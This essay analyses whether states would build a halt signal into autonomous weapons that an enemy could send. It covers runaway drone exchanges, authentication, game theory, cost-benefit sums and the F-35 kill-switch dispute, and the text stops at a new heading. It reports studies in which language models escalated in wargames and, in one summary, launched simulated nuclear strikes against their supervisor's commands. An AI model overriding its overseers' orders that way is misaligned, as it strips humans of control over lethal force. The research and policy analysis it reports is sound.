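# Would States Build a Halt Command That Their Enemies Can Invoke into Autonomous Weapons?

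## What a halt command shared between enemies would be

An adversary-recognized halt command, or shared halt, is a signal that the autonomous weapons of two opposing sides would obey even when it came from the enemy. Armed forces already build weapons that they can stop, but a shared halt would let the other side stop them too. No state has disclosed fielding one, so the main question is whether any government would choose to build it.

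Suppose two countries each keep a few hundred armed drones over a disputed strait. Each routinely jams the other's radio links, so both have programmed their drones to select and attack targets without human approval. A drone mistakes a patrol boat's turn for an attack run and fires. The other side's drones fire back, more drones join in, and within minutes the two fleets are fighting a battle that neither government ordered. The leaders agree by telephone to stop it. Each government can order its own fleet home, but the order reaches only the drones whose links still work. The rest keep fighting, and the drones that received the order are now easy targets for enemy drones that did not. With a shared halt command, a signal from either side's transmitters could stop drones in both fleets.

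*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this kind of runaway exchange a flash war, a spiral of automated attack and counterattack too fast for people to intervene. The stranded drones are the more immediate worry. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pointed out that militaries want autonomy partly so that a vehicle can keep operating without a link to its controllers, and that nobody can call it back while the link is down. Fighting could then continue after the decision to end it, or the failure to stop could wreck the truce talks. Human armies have had the same trouble. Soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815 after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news crossed the Atlantic by ship.

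An autonomous weapon here means one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines the term in nearly the same way in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The weapon's sensors detect heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, and it strikes when what they detect matches a general target profile, so the user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit or when. The definition covers more than the phrase "killer robot" suggests, including mines, which are crude, and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. It does not cover a missile that only steers itself toward a target a person has chosen.

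Some of these weapons have existed for decades, and newer ones have been used in combat. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) lists Israel's Harpy, which homes in on electronic emissions, and the US Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as weapons that probably already meet some governments' definitions of autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier, probably the first deaths of their kind.

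### Who sends the command, and how the weapon checks it

An ordinary stop order comes from somebody in the weapon's own chain of command. A shared halt adds at least one sender on the other side, and the two governments would have to agree on who that is. It could be the head of government, a theater commander, the captain of a ship under attack, or conceivably a computer that watches for runaway exchanges. Giving the authority to a lower rank would speed up the halt, but more people could then trigger one by mistake.

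Newer schemes still divide authority over a weapon only among people who serve the state that owns it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for instance, proposes that certain classes of attack go ahead only when each designated officer's separately administered software lock permits it.

The obvious way to send the halt signal is by radio, which both sides in the strait are jamming. A shared halt has an advantage over an ordinary recall here, because the enemy's transmitters may well be closer to the weapon than its owner's are, and a side that wants the halt to get through can switch off its own jammers. Drones could also pass the message to one another. Underwater vehicles are harder to reach, since seawater blocks most radio. Horowitz and Scharre have already suggested that weapons could communicate with an adversary, using lights, flags, paint or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they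 are. Those markings send information outward, whereas a halt requires the machine to act on a signal it receives.

A weapon that stops for any transmission in the right format will stop for anyone with a radio. It therefore has to check the sender, and the standard way to do that is with a digital signature. The sender signs the message with a private key that stays at the command post. The weapon holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot produce one, so an enemy who takes apart a captured drone learns nothing that would help forge a halt. The message also needs a time, an area and a serial number. Otherwise anyone could record a genuine halt and replay it later.

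*A Next Generation Protective Emblem*, which proposes a protective sign that software could recognize, faces the same problem of misuse and considers encrypting and authenticating the received signal. Such checks establish who sent a command but not why, so an authorized enemy with bad intentions passes them all.

### What "halted" means for different weapons

A halted weapon might hold its fire and otherwise carry on, or return to base, or land where it is, or destroy itself. These options would require very different things of the weapon's owner.

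The mildest version of the command would be "hold fire." Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, treats a weapon's software as holding a set of permissions, and argues that a weapon can lose permission to attack while keeping permission to navigate, sense, follow a target, relay data or go home. Oktenli has damaged sensors and lost links in mind, but the scheme also applies to a halt command. "Hold fire" would remove only the permission to attack. A halted drone that still follows a ship and reports its position is still acting as a scout, so the ship's captain may not feel that anything has stopped.

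The easy case is a loitering drone, which circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. Operators can recall Israel's Rotem, for example, if it has not been used up in an attack. But circling drains the battery, so the drone can hold fire only for a limited time. It must then fly home, which requires working navigation, or come down wherever it is, possibly in enemy hands. An owner who fears capture will prefer that the drone destroy itself, but will then object that a false alarm could destroy a whole fleet.

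A halted ship can wait for days, but it may have to defend itself in that time. If the halt also covers the automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, a ship that complies while a missile is ten seconds away may sink as a result. So a halt for ships almost has to exempt defensive fire, and the two sides then have to agree on what counts as defensive, because a gun that can hit a missile can also hit a halted drone that drifts too near.

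The missile itself has hardly any options. It cannot wait, return or land. At best it can turn aside, dive into the sea or blow up early, and only if its builders gave it a receiver and a way to do so. A subsonic antiship missile covers something like 270 meters a second. If the command takes ten seconds to arrive and clear the checks, the missile is almost three kilometers further on, and in the last moments no command helps at all. (A simple contact mine is worse still, since it has nothing to listen with.)

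Some weapons will therefore strike after a halt ordered in good faith, and the side they hit has to recognize those strikes as the remainder of earlier attacks, not as violations. That seems hard in the middle of a battle unless the two sides have agreed on a grace period beforehand. A halt can also favor one side, since a side that has just launched its missiles may keep most of their effect while the other side's drones return with their warheads unused. A rule to "start no new attacks", with a separate instruction for each class of weapon, looks more plausible than a single rule to "stop everything now", which is probably unworkable.

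After a halt, somebody has to turn the weapons back on. Oktenli argues that a weapon's permissions should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". One clean sensor reading should not restore permission to shoot, because if it did, an enemy could switch that permission on and off with bursts of interference. Recovery should wait for persistent evidence, independent confirmation or a fresh decision by an operator.

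The evidence on a shared halt is mostly political, and the central issue is who decides when the weapons restart. An owner that can restart its weapons alone and at once can end the halt whenever it likes, but requiring the enemy's consent would give the enemy a veto over the owner's forces. A timer of a few hours would be a compromise. CNAS proposed safety measures for the uncrewed systems of the United States and China, but recommended that either country be able to exempt its systems from nearly all of them at any time. If governments want that freedom over rules about frequencies and safe distances, they will surely want it over a command that halts their weapons.

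### Recall, jamming, ceasefires and surrender

The closest thing to a shared halt command is own-side recall, in which a state orders its own weapons to stop and the enemy has no role. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed this kind of recall for cyber weapons in *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022). He urged states to design cyber weapons that they can turn off, and to keep control central so that nobody can interfere when national leaders want to stop.

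Recall is harder to distinguish from a shared halt when the enemy requests it. Under a hotline arrangement, for example, one side could request a stop and the other side's officers would send the order to their own drones. This is still recall as long as an officer can refuse. If a computer forwards every valid request without human approval, the enemy can stop the weapons, so the arrangement is a shared halt even though the request passes through a relay.

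Jamming and hacking also let an enemy stop a weapon, but against the owner's wishes. The distinction is less clear when jamming triggers the weapon's own safety limits. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Oktenli describes it, calls for a system to end an engagement or seek operator input if it cannot finish within its set limits of time, place and conditions. An enemy can force this response by sufficiently degrading the weapon's links and sensors. Oktenli considers the objection that the enemy will jam continuously and create a sanctuary, and replies that letting a weapon act with full authority on bad evidence does nothing to defeat jamming. Oktenli thinks it is better to decide in advance what the weapon may still do.

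So states may already be building weapons that an enemy can, in a sense, cause to hold fire by jamming them. This still falls short of a shared halt because the owner put the limit there to prevent mistakes, a weapon with good enough evidence from its own sensors may go on attacking, and nothing makes the jammer's weapons stop too.

In a ceasefire, leaders agree to stop, commanders pass the order down, and soldiers comply or fail to. This process can be fragile. An unplanned firing in early January 2026 threatened to undo the ceasefire that Thailand and Cambodia had agreed to on 27 December (Geneva Centre for Security Policy [GCSP], 2026). A shared halt command would bypass commanders and act on the weapons directly, which would remove some chances for error but also the chance for a sensible officer to notice that something is wrong.

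A ceasefire hour that both sides load into their weapons beforehand is a borderline case. If the hour is midnight, every drone stops attacking then without an order from anyone. This is a scheduled recall, because each side sets its own clocks and can reset them. It would become a shared halt if the enemy could send a signal that made the drones stop earlier. The Paris Peace Forum's *Toward a Digital Ceasefire* (2026) uses "digital ceasefire" for a different idea, agreements to stop cyber operations, and reports that participants in its discussion acknowledged that many practitioners think a complete stop is impossible.

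Surrender is an old example of fighters obeying a signal from the enemy. The law of war forbids attacking a soldier who surrenders, because that soldier is hors de combat, or out of the fight. If a patrol boat could broadcast a surrender signal that enemy drones recognized, the drones would hold fire because an enemy had told them to, as they would under a shared halt. But the signal would protect only that boat, its crew would become prisoners, and the drones could go on to attack other boats. A shared halt would also stop the sender's own weapons, and nobody would have to surrender.

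### Three designs, and no working example

A shared halt could take one of three forms. In a unilateral broadcast, either side alone can send the halt signal. In a two-key design, the weapons halt only when both sides authorize it. In a third-party-keyed design, a neutral custodian holds a key that is either necessary or sufficient for the halt.

As of early December 2026, public sources record no fielded system of any of these kinds. Secrecy is a less likely explanation here than for most weapons, because the command would work only if at least one hostile government knew about it, though two rivals could in principle keep such an arrangement between themselves.

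The published proposals closest to a shared halt command do not include a way to stop a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled partly on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement regulating dangerous naval maneuvers at sea. It would set rules of behavior for autonomous systems and might include a hotline for incidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* still describes such an agreement as something states could adopt. CNAS added standard signals for uncrewed craft and a way to show that a machine's owner has lost control of it. In the strait, the enemy could learn from that last signal that a drone was acting on its own, but could not use it to stop the drone.

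*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. An adversary would need to be confident that the constraints were real, that nobody could tamper with them, and that the owner was not building replacements without them. A shared halt would need much the same assurances. Unlike a shared halt, an active shield has permanent constraints and gives the enemy no command to invoke.

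The most recent related work, *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), offers mediators and monitors options for dealing with drones. It appeared on 23 November, two days after ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that governments had made no firm commitment to rein in autonomous weapons.

The field is also small. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* recounts a one-day workshop on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons, where one participant guessed that people had spent more working hours on the subject that day than in all the time before it. The remark was offhand, but it makes the absence of a shared halt weaker evidence that states would refuse to build one. States may have considered the idea and turned it down, or hardly anyone may have proposed it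 to them. No working example exists, so the evidence has to come from theories of how enemies bargain and from older cases in which states had to decide whether to make a weapon stoppable or whether to leave themselves vulnerable to an enemy.

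## The shared interest in stopping a fight neither side ordered

The argument for a shared halt has four premises:

1. Automated forces can start or widen a fight that neither government wants.
2. People may be too slow to stop it.
3. A side's ability to recall its own weapons may not be enough.
4. Halting together leaves both sides better off than fighting on.

A government has no reason to let an enemy's signal halt its weapons unless it accepts all four claims. If people were fast enough, they could arrange a halt by telephone. Each side could also stop its own drones if recall reached all of them and neither side feared stopping first.

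### How two defensive rules can add up to a battle

Suppose both fleets in the strait follow a rule that sounds defensive, which is to return fire when fired on. One navy sets its drones to return 1.5 shots, on average, for every shot fired at them, because its admirals think a firm answer deters. The other navy is more cautious and sets its drones to return 0.6. If a drone then fires by mistake, each full round of reply and counter-reply multiplies the shooting by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so every round is a tenth smaller than the last and the exchange dies out.

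Suppose the cautious navy raises its figure to 0.8 after a tense week. The product becomes 1.2, so each round has a fifth more shots than the one before. After twenty rounds, the drones are firing almost forty times as many shots as at the start. If each round takes ten seconds, this escalation takes a little over three minutes.

Real targeting software would be far messier than this toy model, but the model explains why neither navy might foresee an escalation. Whether the exchange grows depends on the product of two numbers, one for how strongly each navy's drones return fire, and each navy knows only its own. A navy could prevent escalation without the enemy's help by setting its own number very low, but a navy whose drones barely shoot back is easy to coerce.

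Shared software could spread the first mistake to other weapons. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, points out that people usually err one at a time and rarely repeat the same mistake, while AI systems could all fail at once and keep failing. If one drone misreads a patrol boat's turn, others running the same program may misread it too.

Governments may also choose aggressive settings on purpose. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which leaders tighten the automatic "red lines" in their drone fleets to look tough during negotiations. A small violation then triggers an automatic response, which crosses a deeper red line on the other side. The scenario is hypothetical, but wanting to look tough in negotiations is a common motive.

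### What a stock exchange has and war lacks

The usual comparison is with the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, the crash began with a large sale of S&P 500 futures. High-frequency trading programs passed the contracts rapidly back and forth, and the falling price set off more selling. Investors who stepped in also sold, which made the fall worse. About $1 trillion in market value vanished within minutes. The futures stopped falling after the exchange's computers paused trading in them for five seconds, and most share prices recovered that afternoon.

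American exchanges already had circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when a broad index falls too fast. The New York Stock Exchange introduced them after the crash of 1987. After the 2010 crash exposed their limits, the markets added breakers for individual stocks.

A circuit breaker works because every trade on an exchange has to pass through the exchange. The exchange can monitor the price and stop everyone at once by refusing their orders, whether or not the trading programs are designed to stop. After the flash crash, the exchanges even canceled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

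Nothing like that stands between two fleets of drones. A shot goes straight from the weapon to the target, so the weapons themselves have to stop firing, and nobody can undo a hit. Nobody can compel the two sides to install the mechanism, either. Markets have regulators, but Johnson notes that no authority above states can enforce a shared set of fail-safes.

Paul Scharre wrote in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes that markets have. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that war still has no good equivalent of a circuit breaker and no way to "call timeout". According to the podcast's summary, he nonetheless thinks that circuit breakers are vital and that a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic. He seems to believe that war needs an equivalent of a circuit breaker but that nobody yet knows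 how to make one.

*Preventing a flash war* proposes that states agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. Treaties would then require a circuit breaker in every military AI system. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance kept running so that commanders could see what was happening.

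This goes further than the incident agreements that Horowitz and Scharre proposed, because it would stop weapons. The halt would take effect when the number of drones passes a limit, rather than when the enemy sends a signal, but an enemy could still trigger it by sending more drones. It also doesn't specify who counts the drones, and two navies that disagree about who fired first will probably disagree about how many drones are in the air.

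The proposal concedes that an aggressor might stay just under the limit and take what it wanted. It would adjust the metric to catch subtler aggression, and it accepts that defenders will suffer some short-term tactical defeats to avoid a wider war. A defense minister would probably struggle to justify those defeats in public.

### What wargames and simulations add

Nobody has watched two large autonomous forces fight, so the evidence for the mechanism comes from games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to allow. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players had also increased the autonomy deliberately to signal resolve, accepting some of the danger as a bargaining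 tactic. This single exploratory game makes the mechanism believable but does not show how often it would operate.

Later experiments put language models in charge of imaginary or real countries in turn-based games. Because speed plays no part in these games, they can instead test whether AI players escalate when they have time to think, and how they handle accidents.

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame in which all five models they tested escalated, in patterns that were hard to predict. Each model played eight countries over fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of the game with one small model, ten times per condition. An instruction of fewer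 than fifty words, telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent. Some escalation remained in every condition, but an owner could evidently remove a good deal of it without the enemy's cooperation.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the strait case, in which three models played rival nuclear powers. Across 21 matches, the program sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the matches. GPT-5.2 twice chose a move short of all-out nuclear war, only for an accident to escalate it to one. Some players reasoned that their own accidents helped them, because the enemy would now think them reckless.

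Payne's menu also included eight concessions, from a token gesture to surrender, and no player chose any of them in any match. The mildest move anyone made was a return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7 percent of moves. A shared halt resembles that move more than it resembles a concession, so the result is slightly less bleak for the idea than it first appears.

Two studies from later in 2026 make it harder to generalize. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 prompts to eight models five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. If a government can't predict what its own system will recommend when asked the same question twice, it will be even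 less able to predict what an enemy's system will do.

The other study found much less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players set their own aims in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Because they ran each version only a few times, League and Dawson say they cannot tell whether escalation comes from the models or from the design of the game. The finding isn't very reassuring for weapons, though, because whoever launches a drone gives it an objective.

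### The record of accidents that stayed small

Skeptics can cite Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), who write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there are no known cases of accidental war. Accidents have often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation, and nuclear-armed states have spent enormous sums to prevent it. Johnson, who is mostly worried about military AI, allows that a country could behave more carefully in a crisis if it were unsure how an enemy's systems would react.

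This is a serious objection, but the forces in that record consisted mainly of people. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a computer's warning of five incoming American missiles, partly because an attack with only five made no sense. He also had time to telephone the radar operators, who saw nothing. Human forces have come closer to disaster when people followed instructions as mechanically as a program would. Johnson blames a dangerous missile test in California during the Cuban Missile Crisis on officers who followed their protocols without asking whether the situation had changed.

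There is much less evidence about automated weapons. Ships and missile batteries have had automatic modes since the 1980s, but militaries have seldom used those modes in combat, as Scharre told 80,000 Hours. Even so, Patriot missile batteries were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. We can infer little from this about two automated fleets shooting at each other.

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unwanted escalation. Escalation is accidental when a state never meant to commit the act, and inadvertent when it meant to act but didn't realize it was crossing the enemy's line. In the strait, only the first shot is an accident. The software fires every later shot as its owner wanted, so better engineering would not necessarily prevent the battle.

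The skeptics are probably right that most such battles would stop short of war, because governments would still decide what to do next. But both sides could have an interest in stopping a fight even if it wouldn't lead to war. They could each lose a few hundred drones and a crewed ship or two, and wish they had been able to stop the fight after the first minute.

### How much time people would have

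Scharre expects machine control to expand over several decades from defending single ships to running whole fronts, with people watching like coaches on the sidelines. Comparisons with trading can exaggerate how fast the fighting would move, however. A trading program can act in microseconds, but a drone flying at 50 meters a second needs more than three minutes to reach a target ten kilometers away. 80,000 Hours' summary of Scharre's views similarly distinguishes physical war, which depends on logistics, from cyberwar, which already moves at machine speed.

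A shared halt is therefore most useful in fights that last from a few minutes to perhaps a few hours, as a clash between drone fleets easily could. The command would arrive too late to stop a ten-second fight, and governments have time to talk if the fighting goes on for days.

Even then, an officer has to notice the fight, suspect that nobody ordered it and decide to stop it. That suspicion may form slowly. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that a country attacked by an autonomous system may not know whether the enemy's leaders intended the attack. In the toy example, the shooting doubles roughly every forty seconds, so five minutes of doubt is a long time. A computer could send the halt faster, but a false halt in the strait could leave a coast undefended, whereas traders lose only a few minutes when a market's circuit breaker trips needlessly.

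### Why recall may fall short

The familiar problem with recalling an autonomous weapon is that its link to base can break, but an enemy's transmitter could be close enough to get a halt command through. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if a drone is ten kilometers from an enemy ship and a hundred from its own base, the ship's signal arrives a hundred times stronger than an equally powerful one from the base.

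But this argument only supports using the enemy's transmitter, not giving the enemy authority over the drone. The owner could sign a recall order with its own key, pass it to the enemy over a hotline, and ask the enemy's ships to broadcast it. The enemy could refuse to send the order but could not forge one. This would still be own-side recall, with the enemy only relaying the order, and it would avoid a receiver that an enemy could exploit.

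So broken links alone make a weaker case for a shared halt than one might expect. They justify an enemy-sent command when the owner can't issue a recall at all, for instance because its headquarters is gone, or when passing messages through a hotline would take too long. (If the weapon's software ignores orders, neither method helps. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which language models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.)

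The better reason to doubt recall is that a government with a perfect link may still be afraid to use it first. Its halted drones would be targets, and a leader who stops alone may look weak at home. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the analyst Burgess Laird adds that weapons programmed to exploit every opening could attack when enemy activity drops, even if the enemy meant the drop as an offer to pause. Payne's AI players also exploited restraint. In matches without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so consistently restrained that its opponents learned to push it, and it lost all four of its matches against other models.

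### What halting together changes

The table illustrates the fear with invented numbers. It shows how many more drones each navy would lose, with navy A's losses first.

| | B fights on | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights on** | 200 / 200 | 30 / 280 |
| **A stops** | 280 / 30 | 0 / 0 |

If A cares only about its own losses, it would rather stop if B stops and fight if B fights. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the only obstacle is that neither navy can be sure the other will stop. The obstacle is worse if A would give up 30 drones to destroy 280 of B's, because A then does better by fighting whether or not B stops. When B reasons in the same way, this is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Preventing a flash war* uses to explain why weapons built to win might escalate. Both navies fight and lose 200 drones, although both would have preferred to lose none.

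A shared halt would remove the two outcomes in which one navy stops alone. If both fleets obeyed the signal, the navies would be choosing only between losing 200 drones each and losing none. Recall can't remove those outcomes, even over a perfect link, because each navy can recall only its own drones.

The halt would have to be sudden, though. Payne found that known deadlines made some players escalate much further. GPT-5.2's typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale of 1,000 when a match had a fixed end, and two matches finished on the last possible turn with a decisive nuclear strike. A navy that knew the shooting would end in ten minutes might spend them attacking with everything it had, which is another reason for any grace period to cover only weapons already on their way.

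The table also assumes that the two navies are doing equally badly. Suppose instead that if the fight continued, A would lose 40 drones, B would lose 260, and A would end up in control of the strait. A would then have little reason to want a halt, even if it never ordered the fight.

A halt is easier to agree on before the fight, when neither navy knows which of them will be ahead. Both might sensibly agree to build one as mutual insurance. The winning navy will feel very differently about the agreement twenty minutes into a battle, when the loser sends the signal.

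## The fear of giving the enemy a way to switch weapons off

The main objection to a shared halt is that the losing navy would break no rule by sending the halt signal. An enemy who can halt a navy's drones will do so when it helps the enemy, which in a fight is mostly when it hurts the navy.

A halt command is a greater threat if the enemy plans its use in advance. Suppose navy B wants an island in the strait. It sends troops across at night in crewed ships, waits for A's drones to take off against them, and broadcasts the halt. Both drone fleets hold fire. B has planned to do without its drones for the next three hours, but A was relying on its drones to stop the landing. B's officers could have planned this a year earlier, perhaps while their diplomats were publicly supporting the halt as a safety measure.

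David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that if a weapon has an off button, "the adversary is going to try very hard to push the button themselves". Danks was talking about a button meant only for the weapon's owner, whereas an adversary could use a shared halt command without that effort.

Danks would rather have a person assess the weapon and its surroundings and decide whether to launch it, accepting that nobody may be able to recall it afterward. That would not have prevented the battle in the strait, because the drones took off on an ordinary patrol and the officer who launched them had no reason to refuse. Danks acknowledged that weapons that loiter for long periods complicate the idea.

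### Forged halts, stolen keys and faulty receivers

The word "backdoor" covers four dangers here. Somebody could forge a halt command, steal a key that signs genuine ones, or exploit a flaw in the weapon's receiver. The enemy could also send a valid halt at a damaging moment.

Digital signatures protect well against forgery because a properly chosen private key is far too long to guess. The enemy already holds a key of its own, so it has less reason to forge a halt command than an outsider would, such as a militia that wants both fleets out of the way. An enemy might still want to forge one to stop only its opponent's fleet, or to make the halt look as if it came from the opponent's own headquarters.

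Theft takes more work to prevent, but the methods are familiar. Several officers in different places can each hold part of a key, so that no single thief or traitor can sign a halt. Keys can also expire every week, so that a drone that has lost contact and can't be told a key was canceled will still stop accepting it within a week. But A's drones also accept B's key, and A can't inspect the safe where B keeps it. If B's guards are careless, a third party could steal the key and halt A's fleet.

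A flaw in the receiver is harder to rule out. A drone has to read a message before it can check the signature, so an error in the code that reads it can let an attacker in before the check begins. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard thought it unlikely that any weapon system could ever be completely invulnerable. After a 2014 review, Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, concluded that nearly all the American systems tested had significant cyber weaknesses.

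Vignard argues that autonomy makes such flaws more dangerous. Every drone of the same class may have the same flaw, so an enemy who finds it once can use it against the whole fleet. A drone that loiters out of contact also gives the enemy longer to find the flaw, and its owner may be unable to detect the problem or send a fix. Even code written for security can contain such flaws. The Heartbleed bug, in software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years.

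An intruder might also hijack the weapon rather than just halt it. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* pointed out in 2015 that someone who takes over a remotely piloted aircraft has to reproduce its controls, while someone who breaks into an autonomous weapon only has to change its high-level orders, which it then carries out itself. Engineers could contain this danger by putting the halt receiver on a separate circuit that can only block firing, so that a flaw could cause a false halt but not a hijacking.

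### A valid halt sent in bad faith

None of this helps when B sends a genuine halt so that it can land its troops. Better authentication may make the problem slightly worse, because A's officers will have no reason to doubt a signal that has passed every check.

If A programmed its drones to obey a halt command only during a real runaway exchange, the drones would have to determine whether anybody had ordered the fight, and officers would need several minutes to work that out. B could also stage an exchange by having a few of its drones fire first.

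A halt sent in good faith could also do harm. An officer on B's side might mistake a routine exercise for the start of a battle and send the signal, leaving A's coast as exposed as a trick would.

### When the trade would be worth making

Whether a government should accept these dangers depends on what the halt would save. A simple test is to build it if

p × s × L > q × D + c

p is the chance of an unwanted exchange over the life of the arrangement, s is the chance that the halt works if one occurs, and L is the loss a working halt would avert. On the other side, q is the chance of a harmful use, D is the damage from it, and c is the cost of building and running the system. L should include only losses that a state's recall of its own weapons would not have averted.

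Suppose a government puts p at 0.05, s at 0.5, L at 100 and D at 200, with L and D in the same units, such as drones, and treats c as zero. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100, or 2.5, and the expected harm is 200 × q. The government should therefore build the halt only if it puts q, the chance of a harmful use, below 1.25 percent. It would have to think the unwanted battle more than four times as likely as the harmful halt.

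These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has a record from which to estimate p, and q is even harder to estimate because the enemy largely chooses it. The more B would gain by stopping A's drones, the likelier B is to stop them, whereas an accident doesn't become more likely because it would do more damage. A cautious government might therefore set q at roughly the chance that the enemy attacks with a plan in which the halt is useful, plus an allowance for honest mistakes. Even a modest c lowers the limit on q, which falls from 1.25 to 0.75 percent if c is 1 instead of zero.

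Setting D at 200 assumes that the enemy's weapons keep fighting. If they halt too, D is only the damage the enemy's other forces can do during the pause. The table keeps the expected benefit at 2.5 and c at zero.

| What a harmful halt does | D | q must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only the owner's weapons | 200 | 1.25% |
| Stops both fleets, and the enemy attacks with crewed forces | 50 | 5% |
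| Stops both fleets, and the enemy gains little but time | 20 | 12.5% |

With D at 50, a harmful halt could be as likely as the unwanted battle itself and the arrangement would still break even. This is a large improvement, and it comes entirely from the fact that the halt is mutual. (It also depends on B's drones really obeying, which A would have to take partly on trust.)

But only a valid halt stops both fleets. An enemy who forges a halt or exploits a flaw can stop A's drones alone and do the full 200 of damage. A 0.5 percent chance of that uses up 1.0 of the 2.5, and the remaining 1.5 allows a 3 percent chance of a valid but harmful halt with D at 50. Good authentication can't prevent a valid halt sent in bad faith, but by making forgery less likely it lets a government tolerate a higher chance of one.

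A stronger and a weaker side would fill in these values differently, and neither would necessarily weight gains and losses as evenly as the formula does. A defense minister who accepts the halt will be blamed if the country loses an island because of it, but will get hardly any credit if it stops a battle after a minute.

### The F-35 and the kill switch nobody has found

Governments have already had to respond to suspicions that a foreigner can switch off equipment they depend on. In March 2025, after President Trump cut off military aid to Ukraine, news outlets across Europe asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon's F-35 office flatly denied it, as Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) reported, and Lockheed Martin's *About the F-35* calls the idea "a false narrative". Belgium's chief of defense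 and the Swiss defense ministry also rejected it. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of such a switch.

The jets' foreign owners do depend on the United States, though. According to TWZ, American-controlled computer networks manage the jets' spare parts and load the files that tell each aircraft where enemy air defenses are. Many electronic components come sealed, and owners have to send them to designated facilities for repair. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense that jets cut off from software updates could still fly, but that enemy air defenses would be much more likely to shoot them down. The United States also expelled Turkey from the program in 2019, mainly for buying Russian air-defense missiles, and withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for.

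The United States has a well-documented but slow way to disable its allies' F-35s, and nobody has found a fast one. The slow one was enough to worry some buyers. Portugal and Canada said publicly that they were reconsidering their options. Canada had planned to buy nearly 90 of the jets but had a contract for only the first 16.

The dispute returned in February 2026, when the Dutch state secretary for defense, Gijs Tuinman, said on a podcast that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. He was discussing what to do if Washington withheld upgrades, according to EurAsian Times' *F-35 Can Be "Jailbroken" Like iPhone If U.S. Withholds Software Upgrades* (2026). In *Jailbreaking the F-35 Fighter Jet* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier connected the remark to governments' growing worry about depending on the United States. Israel had already addressed this problem and is, according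 to TWZ, the only operator to have negotiated the right to fly outside the American network, install its own software and do its heaviest maintenance independently.

The suspicion did not end European orders for the F-35. In March 2025 Lockheed still expected around 600 of the aircraft to be based in Europe by 2035, and Justin Bronk of the British think tank RUSI estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without them. Governments evidently tolerate considerable foreign control over their weapons when an ally holds it and the weapon is hard to replace. A shared halt command would give that control to an enemy, and the owner would gain a safeguard rather than a hard-to-replace weapon.

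### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

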